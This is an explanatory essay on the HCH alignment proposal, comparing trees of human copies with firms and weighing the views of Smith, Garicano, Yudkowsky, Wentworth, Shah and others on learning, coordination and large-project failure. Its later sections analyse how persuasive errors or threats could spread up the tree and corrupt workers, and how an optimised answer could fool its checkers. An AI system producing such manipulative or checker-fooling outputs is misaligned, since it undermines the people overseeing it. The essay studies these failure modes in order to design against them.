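In either version, a worker could test an answer before returning it by asking another copy to complete the next step from a draft, then adding whatever the copy turned out to need. If the time the copy spends doesn't count towards the worker's limit, the test takes only the time needed to write the request, read the reply and revise the answer. This should catch many omissions, such as the number of cells to inject. It would be much less likely to catch a mistaken belief about what matters, since a copy who had read that the laser's electrodes must be very precise would have little reason to try a banister rail.

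## What do institutions gain from workers who learn and remember?

Employees usually get better at a job by doing it, whether or not they write down what they learn. Economists have long considered this a main reason for dividing work. If they are right, institutions succeed partly because their members learn from repeating the same part of the work, a benefit HCH would largely lose.

### Adam Smith's pin factory

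In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a pin factory where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought none could have made even 20 alone and without training. He gave three reasons why dividing the work helps: practice makes people more skilful, they lose no time switching between tasks, and people who concentrate on one operation invent machines for it.

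To show the effect of practice, Smith compared people who made nails. A blacksmith who had never made them could make 200 or 300 bad ones a day, and one who made them occasionally could make 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. Copies of one of these boys would all work at his speed immediately. But copies of the inexperienced blacksmith would never improve, because the copy who made the last nail would have had no more practice than the copy who made the first.

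HCH saves some of the time that workers lose when they switch tasks. Smith complained that country workmen, who changed their tools every half hour, dawdled each time they started something new. An HCH worker has only one task, and a fresh copy needn't be tired or bored. But a new copy has to read how far earlier work has got, whereas a weaver who comes back from the field remembers where he left off with the cloth.

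Smith illustrates invention with a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy noticed that if he tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the machine, the valve would work by itself and he could go and play. An HCH worker asked how to automate the valve might also think of the string. But a worker asked only to open the valve once would be much less likely to notice the pattern, and the worker who assigned that task might not know that there was anything to automate.

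Smith's figures for pins don't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work, because his lone pin-maker was also untrained. HCH could divide work without training the workers, and Smith gives no figure for that case.

### The cost of relearning

If a skill takes L hours to learn and serves N tasks, each of which then takes t hours, the average cost per task is t + L/N. For a skill that takes 20 hours to learn and tasks that take 15 minutes, this gives:

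| Tasks served | Average hours per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.25 |
| 10 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 |

An employee who does 100 of these tasks spends an average of 0.45 hours on each, including the time spent learning the skill. Someone who had to relearn the skill for every task would spend 20.25 hours on each, or 45 times as long. A worker in strict HCH couldn't relearn it at all, because the 20 hours of learning is 80 times the worker's time limit.

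Good notes could save most of this time. Suppose one person learns the skill and spends another 5 hours writing notes that each later worker can read in 3 minutes. Over 100 tasks, the average time per task is 25/100 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.55 hours, only slightly more than the employee's 0.45. Forgetting therefore adds a lot of time mainly when a skill doesn't fit into short notes. Someone also needs 20 hours to learn the skill in the first place, and no worker in the tree has that long.

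### Two models of specialisation

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, modelled a team whose members divide many tasks equally. In a larger team each person has fewer tasks, and can spend more time learning to do each one well. Output per person is

y = B(H, n) − C(n),

where n is the size of the team, H is general knowledge, B is the benefit of specialising and C is the coordination cost. The best size is where one more member would add as much to C as to B.

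If B is 10√n and C is n, for instance, output per person is highest with 25 people, at 50 − 25 = 25. With 100 people, B and C are equal, so output per person is zero. If C doubles to 2n, the best size falls to about six. Adam Smith had argued that the size of the market limits specialisation, but Becker and Murphy thought that coordination costs often limit it sooner. For example, a large city has many doctors with the same speciality, although it has enough patients for them to specialise further.

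Copies who share a goal might lose less output to coordination than ordinary colleagues do. But B grows with the team because its members have time to learn, and HCH workers don't have that time. If B stayed at 10 for every team size, output per person would be 10 − n, which is highest for a team of one. HCH doesn't need each worker to be efficient, but the tree would then have to succeed through the amount of labour alone, without the gains from specialised skill that human teams get in the model.

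In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano asked who in an organisation should learn what, given that learning and asking someone else both take time. In his model, most workers should learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to a smaller group of specialists, who pass the rarest problems up to an even smaller group.

Suppose a rare problem takes 20 hours to learn to solve, and each of 100 workers meets it twice a year. Training everyone takes 2,000 hours. Training one specialist takes 20 hours, and if each of the 200 questions takes half an hour, the total is 120 hours. But if each worker met the problem 50 times a year, the questions alone would take 2,500 hours, and training everyone would take less time.

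The number of workers a specialist can help depends on how often they ask and how long each answer takes. If workers can't solve a share q of their problems, and answering each question takes the specialist a share h of the time between one worker's problems, the specialist can serve 1/(hq) workers. With both shares at 10%, that is 100 workers. If the workers learned enough to halve q, one specialist could serve 200, but all 200 would need the extra training.

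In HCH, workers pass hard questions down instead of up, to copies who know no more than they do. If the top worker doesn't understand second derivatives, neither do the copies. A copy can offer another 15 minutes and more helpers, which is useful when a question is too long for one person. Garicano's specialist can also help when a question is too difficult, and has probably answered similar ones before.

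Managers in real firms also delegate work, which this model leaves out. But they often delegate to someone who knows more about the task than they do.

### Inventors, surgeons and programmers

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that inventors have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. They can respond by studying longer or by specialising more narrowly, and specialists then need to work in teams. He found that American inventors had over time become older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work with others. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the age at which Nobel laureates and other noted innovators did their celebrated work rose by about six years over the 20th century.

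Other changes, such as more expensive equipment or employers who demand more qualifications, may have contributed to these trends. But if Jones is right, the growth of teamwork in science is weak evidence for HCH. Scientists divide problems because each has spent years learning a different part of the subject, whereas HCH divides problems among people who have all learned the same things.

In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano separated a person's general skill from what they learn in one workplace. They studied 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Many surgeons worked at more than one hospital, so a surgeon could have recent experience at one and little at another. The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the lower their patients' death rate there. Recent operations at other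 hospitals made no significant difference.

A copied surgeon would keep the training that both hospitals relied on. But the copy would lose whatever it learned about a particular hospital after being copied. Huckman and Pisano thought such knowledge might include how to work with the hospital's staff and equipment. The study wasn't an experiment, so the pattern could partly reflect hospitals sending more patients to surgeons who were already doing well there. Surgery also requires people to coordinate their movements in one room, which HCH workers don't have to do.

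In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), Huckman, Bradley Staats and David Upton studied software teams at an Indian company. They measured familiarity as the average number of earlier projects that each pair of teammates had worked on together. Teams performed better when their members were more familiar with each other and when they had more experience in their current roles. Years spent at the company had no consistent effect.

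This result is mixed evidence for HCH. Copies would know one another's habits from the start, but they can't learn that a particular colleague knows the payment system or tends to forget about old browsers. Managers may also keep successful teams together, in which case good performance causes some of the familiarity.

### Yudkowsky's one-day workers

The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged HCH on learning in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He asked how a system made of copies of one person could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks, if each copy started out knowing only arithmetic, was clever enough to learn algebra in a day, and stopped existing at the end of that day.

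Training a network means adjusting its numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The gradient shows how the error changes with each weight, and the Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which show how the gradient itself changes. The Hessian can help to choose better adjustments, but for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing it out. If g(w) is the gradient at weights w, and H is the Hessian, its effect in a direction v is approximately

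Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w)] / ε,

where ε is a small number. Two gradients are enough to calculate this.

Someone who knows only arithmetic can do the subtraction and division if another person supplies the gradients. The hard part is seeing that this calculation would be useful. Yudkowsky chose the example because he thought no everyday comparison would explain it well enough for an engineer to use. He added that even if such a comparison existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

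He accepted that the workers could succeed by acting as parts of a computer, following rules for a program that none of them understood. But then their good intentions would not influence what the program did, so the tree could be capable without being safe. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful process together, and said that amplification has to improve capability without creating such a process. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can divide intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments. He also expected that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers.

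In the comments, a defender of HCH asked whether 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, could match one scientist with a year. A sceptic thought they probably could, but doubted that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. The 10 million would have about 1.7 million hours between them, against 40 for the one, but the sceptic guessed that a newcomer might need a day or two to absorb earlier discoveries. A newcomer with a week would then have several days left to add something, while one with ten minutes would run out of time before finishing the reading.

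The defender replied that nobody has to absorb a whole theory. If the world satisfies conditions A and B according to a theory, one worker can be responsible for A and another for B. On this view, people can divide among themselves any knowledge they can express formally, and intuition only helps them reach conclusions they could also reach through many small steps.

This is a good answer if the workers know which steps to take. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, with ten possible moves at each one. That makes 10³⁰ sequences to try. An expert who can narrow each step to two promising moves has only about a billion. Ideal HCH has enough workers for either search, but a real system doesn't. The defender also warned that a large search could turn up an answer that fools the people checking it.

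The same defender thought there was a good chance that people could learn to divide tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, and expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Some parts of the work could be left to ordinary people and divided only if someone challenged them. When another commenter asked about the demonstrations two years later, the defender said there hadn't been any and that progress had been reasonable but much slower than they had hoped.

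### Ramanujan and the steps nobody can explain

Rohin Shah suggested the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a hard case for factored cognition. As Shah tells the story, Ramanujan could hear a difficult problem and answer at once. When people asked how, he said he had seen that the answer should be a continued fraction and had asked himself which one. This way of solving problems seems to leave no subquestions to give to anyone else.

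Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, argued that Ramanujan's flash of insight was less unusual than it looks. Most people can answer 8 × 5 or catch a ball without knowing how their brain does it. Harth thinks that all thinking consists of such steps, and that people call a step intuition only when they can't explain its result afterwards. An expert can do more in one step. A chess master may see immediately that a position is bad, while a beginner would have to work through many moves.

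If Harth is right, HCH can't divide these steps, so it has to either rely on the ones the copied person already has or help workers develop new ones. Developing them usually takes talent and a lot of practice. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours, though he doubts it is literally true. That is 40,000 times as long as an HCH worker has.

He also argued that understanding grows by alternating between questions and answers. Someone trying to prove there are infinitely many primes might start by assuming there are finitely many, and only later see that they should ask how to construct another one. In his rough model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction c, so after t questions it has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ.

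Suppose an HCH worker asks 20 questions, and the helpers' answers are so good that each one increases the worker's understanding by 10%. The worker's understanding then grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Someone working alone might gain only 0.01% from each question, but they would catch up after about 19,000 questions. At five seconds each, that takes a little over 26 hours, and they can keep learning for years afterward.

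The model is less damaging if workers can pass on their understanding. A worker could send everything it has learned to a copy and ask the copy to continue. With a gain of 6.7 times per worker, the chain would still make progress if half the understanding were lost each time, but not if more than about 85% were lost. The result depends on how well notes preserve understanding, and the physicists' failure to build a TEA laser from written sources suggests that the loss can be large. Harth's steady growth is also an assumption, and people who think alone for years often get stuck.

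### Could HCH start with experts?

The simplest reply is to copy an expert. A tree of experienced mathematicians wouldn't have to rediscover algebra before working on neural networks.

But dividing the work can prevent experts from using their skill. Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* discusses an example from Wei Dai. Someone who has learned to translate French from many examples may be able to use that skill only on whole sentences. If the tree divides a sentence so that nobody sees all of it, the translation gets worse. After enough division, a worker may know no French and be able to suggest only using a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss, and leaves open whether enough copies of such a limited worker could together still become arbitrarily capable.

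A designer could stop dividing the work while the pieces are still large enough for the expert. That works for a sentence, but an expert may need weeks to judge a new scientific theory. Another difficulty, from Jones's research, is that experts increasingly know only a narrow part of their field. The designer could copy several experts and send each question to the right one, as Garicano's firm does, but then the tree would no longer consist of copies of one person.

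Longer working times would help, but they would make training more expensive. Training a model on 10,000 examples of people working for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours of human work. If each example took a month, the total would be more than 800 years of work. Yudkowsky recalled that Christiano had limited workers to a day for this reason.

### Could it write its own textbooks?

Another reply is that the tree could learn a new subject by writing a textbook about it, as human scientists do. Later workers would then start from what earlier ones had discovered, even if none of them remembered discovering it.

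A 300-page textbook takes ten hours to read at two minutes a page, even without doing the exercises. No HCH worker has that long, but 60 workers could each read five pages and report anything relevant to a question. This should work well for facts and rules that people can use separately. For example, one rule in calculus is to multiply by the power and lower the power by one, so x³ becomes 3x². Someone who knows only arithmetic and some notation can apply this rule without understanding what a derivative is.

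HCH would work less well when a reader needs to connect ideas from many pages. The worker who finds the rule for derivatives may not know that another worker needs a faster way to train a network, and that worker may not know to ask about derivatives. Students spend months on exercises partly to learn to notice such connections themselves.

The workers in the tree would also have to write the book. Human authors can usually draw on years of study and on the work of people who spent their careers developing the subject. Short-lived workers would have to write the explanations before anyone in the tree understood the subject well enough to know which ones were needed. They could keep the finished book in strong HCH's shared memory, but in strict HCH someone would have to send its contents along with the questions.

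Distillation gives the system another way to remember, because the trained model keeps what it learns from one round to the next even though each worker in the ideal tree forgets. But the model learns to predict the tree's answers, so it can produce a good answer faster without the tree understanding anything new. Christiano hoped the system could learn a good policy for using outside information, including the knowledge of human experts, and store what it found in the trained model. It could then learn French from people who speak it instead of working it out from a dictionary, but it would have to judge when their advice was safe to use.

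## What advantages would HCH have over a human institution?

A firm has to pay for every hour of work, and its employees have their own careers to look after. Ideal HCH has unlimited workers who all want the same thing, so the record of human institutions may make HCH look less promising than it is. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah both argued this against John Wentworth, who expected HCH to be incompetent in the same ways as real bureaucracies. Dai was fairly sceptical of HCH himself, but he thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and free labour wouldn't solve the problems organisations have.

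### Would a shared goal remove the waste?

Economists know many ways in which conflicting interests waste money. Dai (2019) listed several in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, an essay about companies whose workers are all AIs loyal to one chief executive. Owners have to monitor managers, who may put their own interests first. Employees spend effort looking good to their bosses. Two departments may miss a mutually beneficial deal because each suspects the other of hiding something. In human companies, coordination costs grow faster than the number of employees, and Dai thought this was why companies stop growing. An AI company would avoid almost all the costs that come from conflicting interests, so he saw no efficiency reason why copies of a single AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

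Discussing HCH, Dai said that economic theories of the firm all trace inefficiency to differences in what people want. Without such differences, he thought, it would be hard to explain why large firms exist, since everyone could work as an independent contractor. But Coase's explanation of firms doesn't depend entirely on conflict, since even honest people with a shared goal would have to find out the relevant prices.

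Wentworth had studied the same theories and concluded that a major limit on organisations is credit assignment, working out which contributions led to a success or failure. Economists usually treat this as a question of whom to reward, but Wentworth thought the information itself matters at least as much, as it does with prices. Suppose an HCH tree badly underestimates the cost of a tunnel, though none of its workers lied. Someone still has to find the mistake among thousands of answers, and it may be in how a worker combined two correct answers.

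Wentworth's *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* begins with a car dealership whose salespeople don't know which cars the marketing department is advertising, so a customer who phones about an advert confuses them. This happens because the two departments sit apart and rarely talk, not because anyone is hiding anything. The salespeople would also need a list of the advertised cars in a form they could use. In HCH, one branch could write the adverts while another prepared answers for customers, and the second branch would have the same problem unless a worker above both thought to pass on the list.

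Dai asked how anyone could learn about HCH from real organisations, where people have a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. Dai wanted to see Wentworth's model instead, if he had one that predicted the same trouble among copies with one goal. Wentworth replied that some groups come close to sharing a goal. Most of the start-ups where he had worked had about 20 people who seemed to want the same thing and weren't trying to take credit from one another. They still had plenty of coordination problems.

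This is one person's memory of a few firms, and we can't tell from it how much worse those problems would have been among selfish colleagues. But it fits what happened on the Boeing 787, where conflicting interests caused some of the trouble and the rest could have happened even with honest partners.

Copies of a person would also keep that person's habits. Wentworth pointed out that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers, avoid tests they expect to fail and blame mistakes on someone else, often by reflex. Shah was instead thinking of an AI trained to do its task about as well as a person but without the person's other desires. He thought producing such an AI was the hard part. Using one would also weaken one of the original reasons for HCH, that an AI that imitates a trustworthy person should be safer than one trained in some other way to get results.

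### Can free labour solve coordination?

Human organisations have to limit how many people they hire, so Dai asked whether coordination would still be scarce if HCH could add coordinators almost for free. Wentworth gave this point some weight, because particularly good coordinators are extremely expensive. But he noted that most institutions don't spend the largest part of their budget on coordinators, and reasoned that they would spend more if hiring more coordinators kept helping.

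Wentworth also suggested a reason to doubt this inference. Managers decide whom to hire, and they may avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence. Another reason for doubt is that a firm won't hire a coordinator who costs $100,000 a year and saves it $60,000, however many such people it could use, whereas HCH would use them all. A commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that the value a team creates grows with the square root of its size. If so, a firm would need 100 times the staff to produce ten times as much. Few firms could afford to hire that many people, but ideal HCH could still use them.

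Free labour doesn't give anyone more time to read, though. The top worker still has only 15 minutes, including the time it takes to read what coordinators report. Suppose ten coordinators each read ten of the top worker's 100 answers and report any conflicts. They would examine only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs, because most pairs would be split between coordinators. HCH could instead assign a worker to every pair, as it could with the parts of a product, and report only the conflicts to the top worker. But this would find a conflict only if it was apparent from the two answers alone.

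Another commenter proposed going further and spending 90% or even 99% of the work on making HCH run better, by watching for mistakes, designing procedures and training workers to reason well. In a tree of 10,101 workers, spending 99% this way would leave about 100 workers for the question itself. Wentworth replied that HCH would have to do this extra work too. He thought designing good procedures and oversight was about as hard as the alignment problem researchers wanted HCH to help solve, if not harder.

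### One manual for every copy

Wentworth did accept one of Shah's arguments, about preparation. A company that wants its staff to follow an elaborate procedure has to train each employee. If the manual takes 200 hours to study, training 10,101 employees takes about two million hours. In HCH, one person studies it for 200 hours before the copying begins, and every copy then knows it, so the designers can use a much more sophisticated procedure than any firm could teach.

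William Saunders, an alignment researcher, has described what such preparation might involve by setting out three ways to picture an HCH worker. In the first, which he called Mechanical Turk after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a man called Bob receives a question in ordinary language, thinks briefly and relies on his own good sense. In the second, the Lookup Table, safety researchers led by Alice write down 100 million questions that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each question, they add the subquestions to ask and simple code for combining the answers, so the tree doesn't need Bob.

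In the third picture, the Overseer's Manual, Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions safely, tests them on people like Bob, and hires Bob to follow them. Saunders compared Bob to a trained translator, who can translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could write down the translations of all of them.

Saunders thought the Mechanical Turk picture leaves out much of what might make HCH safe. Well-meaning workers could still hand control to an unsafe process, by accident or on purpose, and he hoped Alice's team could prevent this through careful design.

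A manual could make HCH more capable too, as Gertrude Blanch's worksheets did for her human computers. It might require every answer about a test to include the test's conditions, which would help prevent the kind of omission that mattered for the 787's battery. But it couldn't list which parts of a new aircraft affect each other, because nobody knows that yet when they write the manual.

A commenter objected that Saunders's stronger pictures lose some of HCH's appeal. Part of the hope was that people could reason sensibly about problems nobody had foreseen, whereas Alice's team would have to notice and solve all the critical problems in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that Bob could at least notice a typo in a question and still answer it correctly, whereas a table might not.

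Shah imagined that a group of his own copies would do much better than he could alone if they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Workers in strict HCH couldn't adapt it, since none of them would remember what went wrong last time. The designers would have to improve it beforehand, probably by watching real people use it. Wentworth said that if so much depends on the procedure, it should be central to proposals like HCH, and testing it on people should be a high priority. He knew of nobody doing this except Ought, in some of its work.

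Shah also expected HCH to escape some of the rules that outsiders impose on large organisations but not on small teams. A commenter suggested that an AI might face similar burdens, for example if its developers required all its reasoning to be transparent. Shah was unsure whether a transparency rule would be such a burden. But he mostly disagreed that developers' feedback on an AI's reasoning would be as harmful as outsiders' rules, because he expected developers to give feedback much more carefully than outsiders make rules.

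### Does a bigger tree do better?

Even an approximation to HCH could be far larger than any human institution. Shah gave the example of 100 rounds of amplification and distillation in which each worker can ask two subquestions. Each round adds a level to the tree, so after 100 rounds the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) workers. Shah said the approximation would probably be rather bad, but he thought a group of this size could use strategies that no human bureaucracy can.

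Wentworth answered that as bureaucracies grow, their problems seem to get worse. Perhaps this reverses at some enormous size, but people could say the same about any plan that fails at ordinary sizes. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a group of workers with 15 minutes each does at least slightly better than a smaller group or a single worker. He expected it would, partly because of HCH's other advantages and partly because small real-world teams seem to him to beat individuals.

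A worker in HCH who finds delegation unhelpful can answer alone, so a bigger tree should do no worse than a smaller one if workers judge well when to delegate. But a worker who answers alone has only 15 minutes, which isn't enough for a hard question.

Wentworth thought a group of his own copies would do basically fine, mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies. He expected a small team of them to do much better than he could alone. But he distrusted this kind of thought experiment. Most people probably think an office full of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and he suspected that most of those people are wrong, because ordinary offices already consist of fairly typical people.

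### When every answer has to be right

A bigger tree also has more places where someone can make a mistake. The following figures are invented to show how much this could matter. Take Ought's tree of 10,101 workers, and suppose that each gives a wrong answer 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. If a single wrong answer ruins the result, the chance of success is

0.999¹⁰¹⁰¹ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

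HCH has a cheap remedy. Three workers can answer each question separately, and the tree can use the answer that at least two of them give. If each is wrong with probability p, the chance that two or more are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which is about 0.0003% when p is 0.1%. The chance that the majority is right at all 10,101 points is then about 97%. This takes 30,303 workers. Few firms would pay three people to do every job, but ideal HCH could easily do so.

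The improvement depends on the three workers making their mistakes independently, but copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the mistakes are ones that every copy would make. Then all the copies give the same wrong answer to 0.01% of questions, and the tree's chance of success falls from 97% to about 36%. Asking 100 copies instead of three would hardly raise that chance. Having them use different methods might raise it more, for the same reason that Blanch checked her tables by taking differences instead of repeating the calculations.

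The assumption that one mistake ruins everything is pessimistic. A small error in the price of a station may not change which transit system is better, and a worker may notice an absurd answer. But a majority vote requires answers that can match. Two copies who multiply the same numbers should agree exactly, while two who suggest how to improve a bus route may give different answers that are both good.

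Christiano considered a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If workers pick among the 100 at random and those with good answers cannot agree, there may be no way to reduce the chance of a bad result below 1%. The workers would have to discuss and criticise one another's suggestions, which leaves less time for the question.

### How persuasive errors could spread

Wentworth was more worried about errors that people want to repeat. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, each worker above may pass it on, whether or not it is true. In an enormous tree, many workers will produce messages like this, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people found hardest to resist, even if every worker meant well.

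Wentworth didn't put numbers on this, but a simple model shows when it would happen. Suppose each worker asks b subquestions, so that a tree with d levels of delegation has bᵈ workers at the bottom. A fraction e of these workers return a persuasive error, and each worker above passes it up with probability s. An error has to get past d workers to enter the final answer, so the expected number that do is

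e × bᵈ × sᵈ = e × (b × s)ᵈ.

If b × s is more than 1, this number grows as the tree gets deeper. If it is less than 1, the number shrinks. With 100 subquestions per worker and one error for every 1,000 workers at the bottom, both invented figures, the model gives:

| Levels of delegation | Errors at the bottom | In the final answer if s = 5% | In the final answer if s = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
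| 4 | 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.00006 |
| 6 | 1 billion | 16 | 0.00002 |

If each worker has 100 helpers, a deep enough tree will fill up with errors unless workers stop more than 99% of the persuasive ones, so even 95% is too low.

The model also shows why the surviving errors would be unusually persuasive. Suppose workers pass on 0.1% of dull errors and 5% of persuasive ones, and there are a million dull errors for every persuasive one at the bottom. Each level multiplies the ratio of persuasive to dull errors by 50. Four levels multiply it by 50⁴, or 6.25 million, so about six persuasive errors reach the top for every dull one.

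Keeping b × s below 1 may be difficult, because workers have to pass on something. Suppose a worker reads 100 answers and has room to repeat one point from them. An average point then has a 1% chance of being passed on, so b × s is 1, and for any falsehood more striking than average it is above 1. Important discoveries spread upwards in the same way, so a worker can't solve the problem by ignoring everything surprising. Other questions are safer, because a worker who is adding two numbers, for example, will notice if one of the answers is an essay.

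Shah agreed that this could become a major problem for HCH, but he didn't think there was good real-world evidence that it alone is enough to make teams useless. Human societies face the same pressure and still achieve a lot, although Wentworth thinks our civilisation suffers from it significantly.

### Keeping errors out

Workers can lower s by checking answers before passing them on. A check that catches a share c of errors reduces s to s × (1 − c). If b is 100 and s is 5%, b × s is 5, and the check has to catch more than 80% of errors to bring it below 1. Two independent checks that each catch 60% would be enough, because only 16% of errors would get past both, and b × s would fall to 0.8.

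Independent checking is even harder to achieve for errors that get far up the tree than for simple mistakes. These are the errors that the copied person finds convincing, and the workers who check them are copies of that person. A commenter suggested copying a team of researchers instead, so that each point of the tree would have people with different views. An argument that fools one of them might not fool the others, though they would have to spend some of their time explaining things to each other.

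The result of an experiment doesn't depend on what anyone finds convincing. The same commenter asked Wentworth about a version of HCH whose workers could test a large share of the subquestions in a laboratory. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about a group of his own copies if they could run experiments, but that they might manage without them because people already have a vast amount of evidence about the world.

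Workers wouldn't need to test every answer. Suppose they can run a test only at every second level, and it stops 98% of the persuasive errors that would otherwise get through. Then b × s alternates between 5 and 0.1, so the number of errors halves every two levels.

But experiments can't settle everything. Workers comparing two transit systems could test how quickly passengers board a train, but they couldn't use a test to decide how to weigh lower costs now against higher costs later. People also have to choose which tests to run, and they may avoid tests that would count against their own answers.

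Christiano proposed limiting how much any worker can read, a more drastic defence that Saunders discusses in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A misleading philosophical argument or a threat could turn a worker against the system, and that worker could then spread the message to others. The more copies of the worker there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go wrong. The limit would help because a misleading argument takes space. Workers could still pass on longer material without looking at it.

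He guessed that the system would probably be safe if a worker could receive only 10⁸ different messages, and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, those limits correspond to messages of two words and about seven words. With only 10⁸ possible messages, the designers would have a better chance of verifying that none could corrupt a worker.

This protection would take away much of HCH's capability. Saunders points out that designers could replace a worker who reads so little with a table of prepared responses. The worker could no longer use judgement that depends on seeing the whole problem, so people would have to find explicit steps for all the reasoning before they built the system. He said that understanding this made him more nervous about whether the approach would work. HCH would also lose much of its advantage over an institution, because workers who read two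 words at a time could make little use of an expert's education or good sense.

Wentworth called copying people a potential game changer, but called HCH a terrible way to organise the copies. He thought copies of himself would do well in something more like a society, with small teams working in person, online forums where the teams could talk, and rewards for solving problems. A commenter thought that strong HCH could support such a society in principle, but only if workers could reliably pass references to one another, which the commenter doubted.

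## How often do large coordinated projects fail?

Nearly all the institutions that people cite in favour of HCH succeeded. The usual examples are car companies and finished proofs, and hardly anyone mentions firms that closed or programmes that governments cancelled. Judging a method only by its successes is survivorship bias, and to correct for it we need to know how often large groups fail.

### Learning from survivors

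The management researcher Jerker Denrell studied this mistake in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other organisations, but they can only watch those that still exist, and business books concentrate on the most successful. Denrell showed that a risky practice can therefore look good even if it doesn't help the average firm.

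Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn $1 million a year. Another 100 take a gamble, and half of them earn $5 million while the other half lose $3 million and close. The average gambler also earns $1 million. But someone who studies only the 150 survivors will find that the gamblers earn five times as much as the cautious firms. Stanford GSB (2004), describing Denrell's work, notes that the same thing happens inside firms, because they promote the managers who did well and remove those who did badly. Ambitious people may then copy risks that ended other managers' careers.

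Dividing a hard job among many separate teams may be a gamble of this kind. A firm that gets the interfaces right could produce another System/360, while one that gets them wrong may spend years on rework and close before anyone studies it. We don't know that dividing work is so risky, but we couldn't find out by looking only at surviving firms. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) found a similar problem well beyond business, where people report failures less than successes and so leave others unaware of the problems around them.

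Bayes' rule shows how much a list of successes leaves out. Suppose dividing a hard problem works either 10% of the time or 60% of the time, and we think the two rates are equally likely. If we pick one attempt at random and it succeeded, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

Now suppose we pick a project from a list that contains only successes. It is certain to have succeeded whichever rate is correct, so the probability stays where it was:

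(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

We can't tell how often large projects fail from a list of successes, however long, unless we also know how many were attempted. Sixty successes could come from 100 attempts, a 60% success rate, or from 600 attempts, a 10% success rate.

A method that works 10% of the time can still be useful if people can tell when it has worked. With 22 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. An economy works a little like this, since many firms can try to make a better battery and customers buy the one that works. HCH could also make many attempts, but if nobody can test the answers, a worker would have to pick the right one from 22 by judgement alone.

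### Budgets, deadlines and benefits

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford, has assembled probably the best-known record of how they turn out. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database covers more than 16,000 projects going back to 1910, including Olympic Games and nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner used it in their book *How Big Things Get Done*, and gave the main results in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club:

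| Targets met | Share of projects | Out of 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Nearly 48% | 480 |
| Budget and schedule | 8.5% | 85 |
| Budget, schedule and expected benefits | 0.5% | 5 |

The benefits are things like the number of passengers a project moves, as Gardner (2023) explains in *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*.

The 99.5% of large projects that miss the combined target in the last row need not all be failures in the ordinary sense. A railway that opens late misses it even if it stays on budget and carries all the expected passengers. If projects had an even chance of meeting each of the three targets, and the outcomes were independent, only one in eight would meet them all.

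In an earlier article for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg estimated that about one megaproject in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers the promised benefits. He multiplied these shares to get about one in a thousand that succeeds at all three. But that calculation assumes that meeting one target makes the others no more likely. Delays usually cost money, so a project that is on schedule is more likely to be on budget. If the same projects met all three targets, the share would be one in ten.

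The results also depend on which budget researchers use. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) compares the final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the budget at the time of the decision to build. Suppose a government approves a bridge at $100 million, signs a contract for $130 million and finally pays $143 million. The overrun is 43% by the paper's measure but 10% if measured from the contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose the earlier budget because they wanted to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information.

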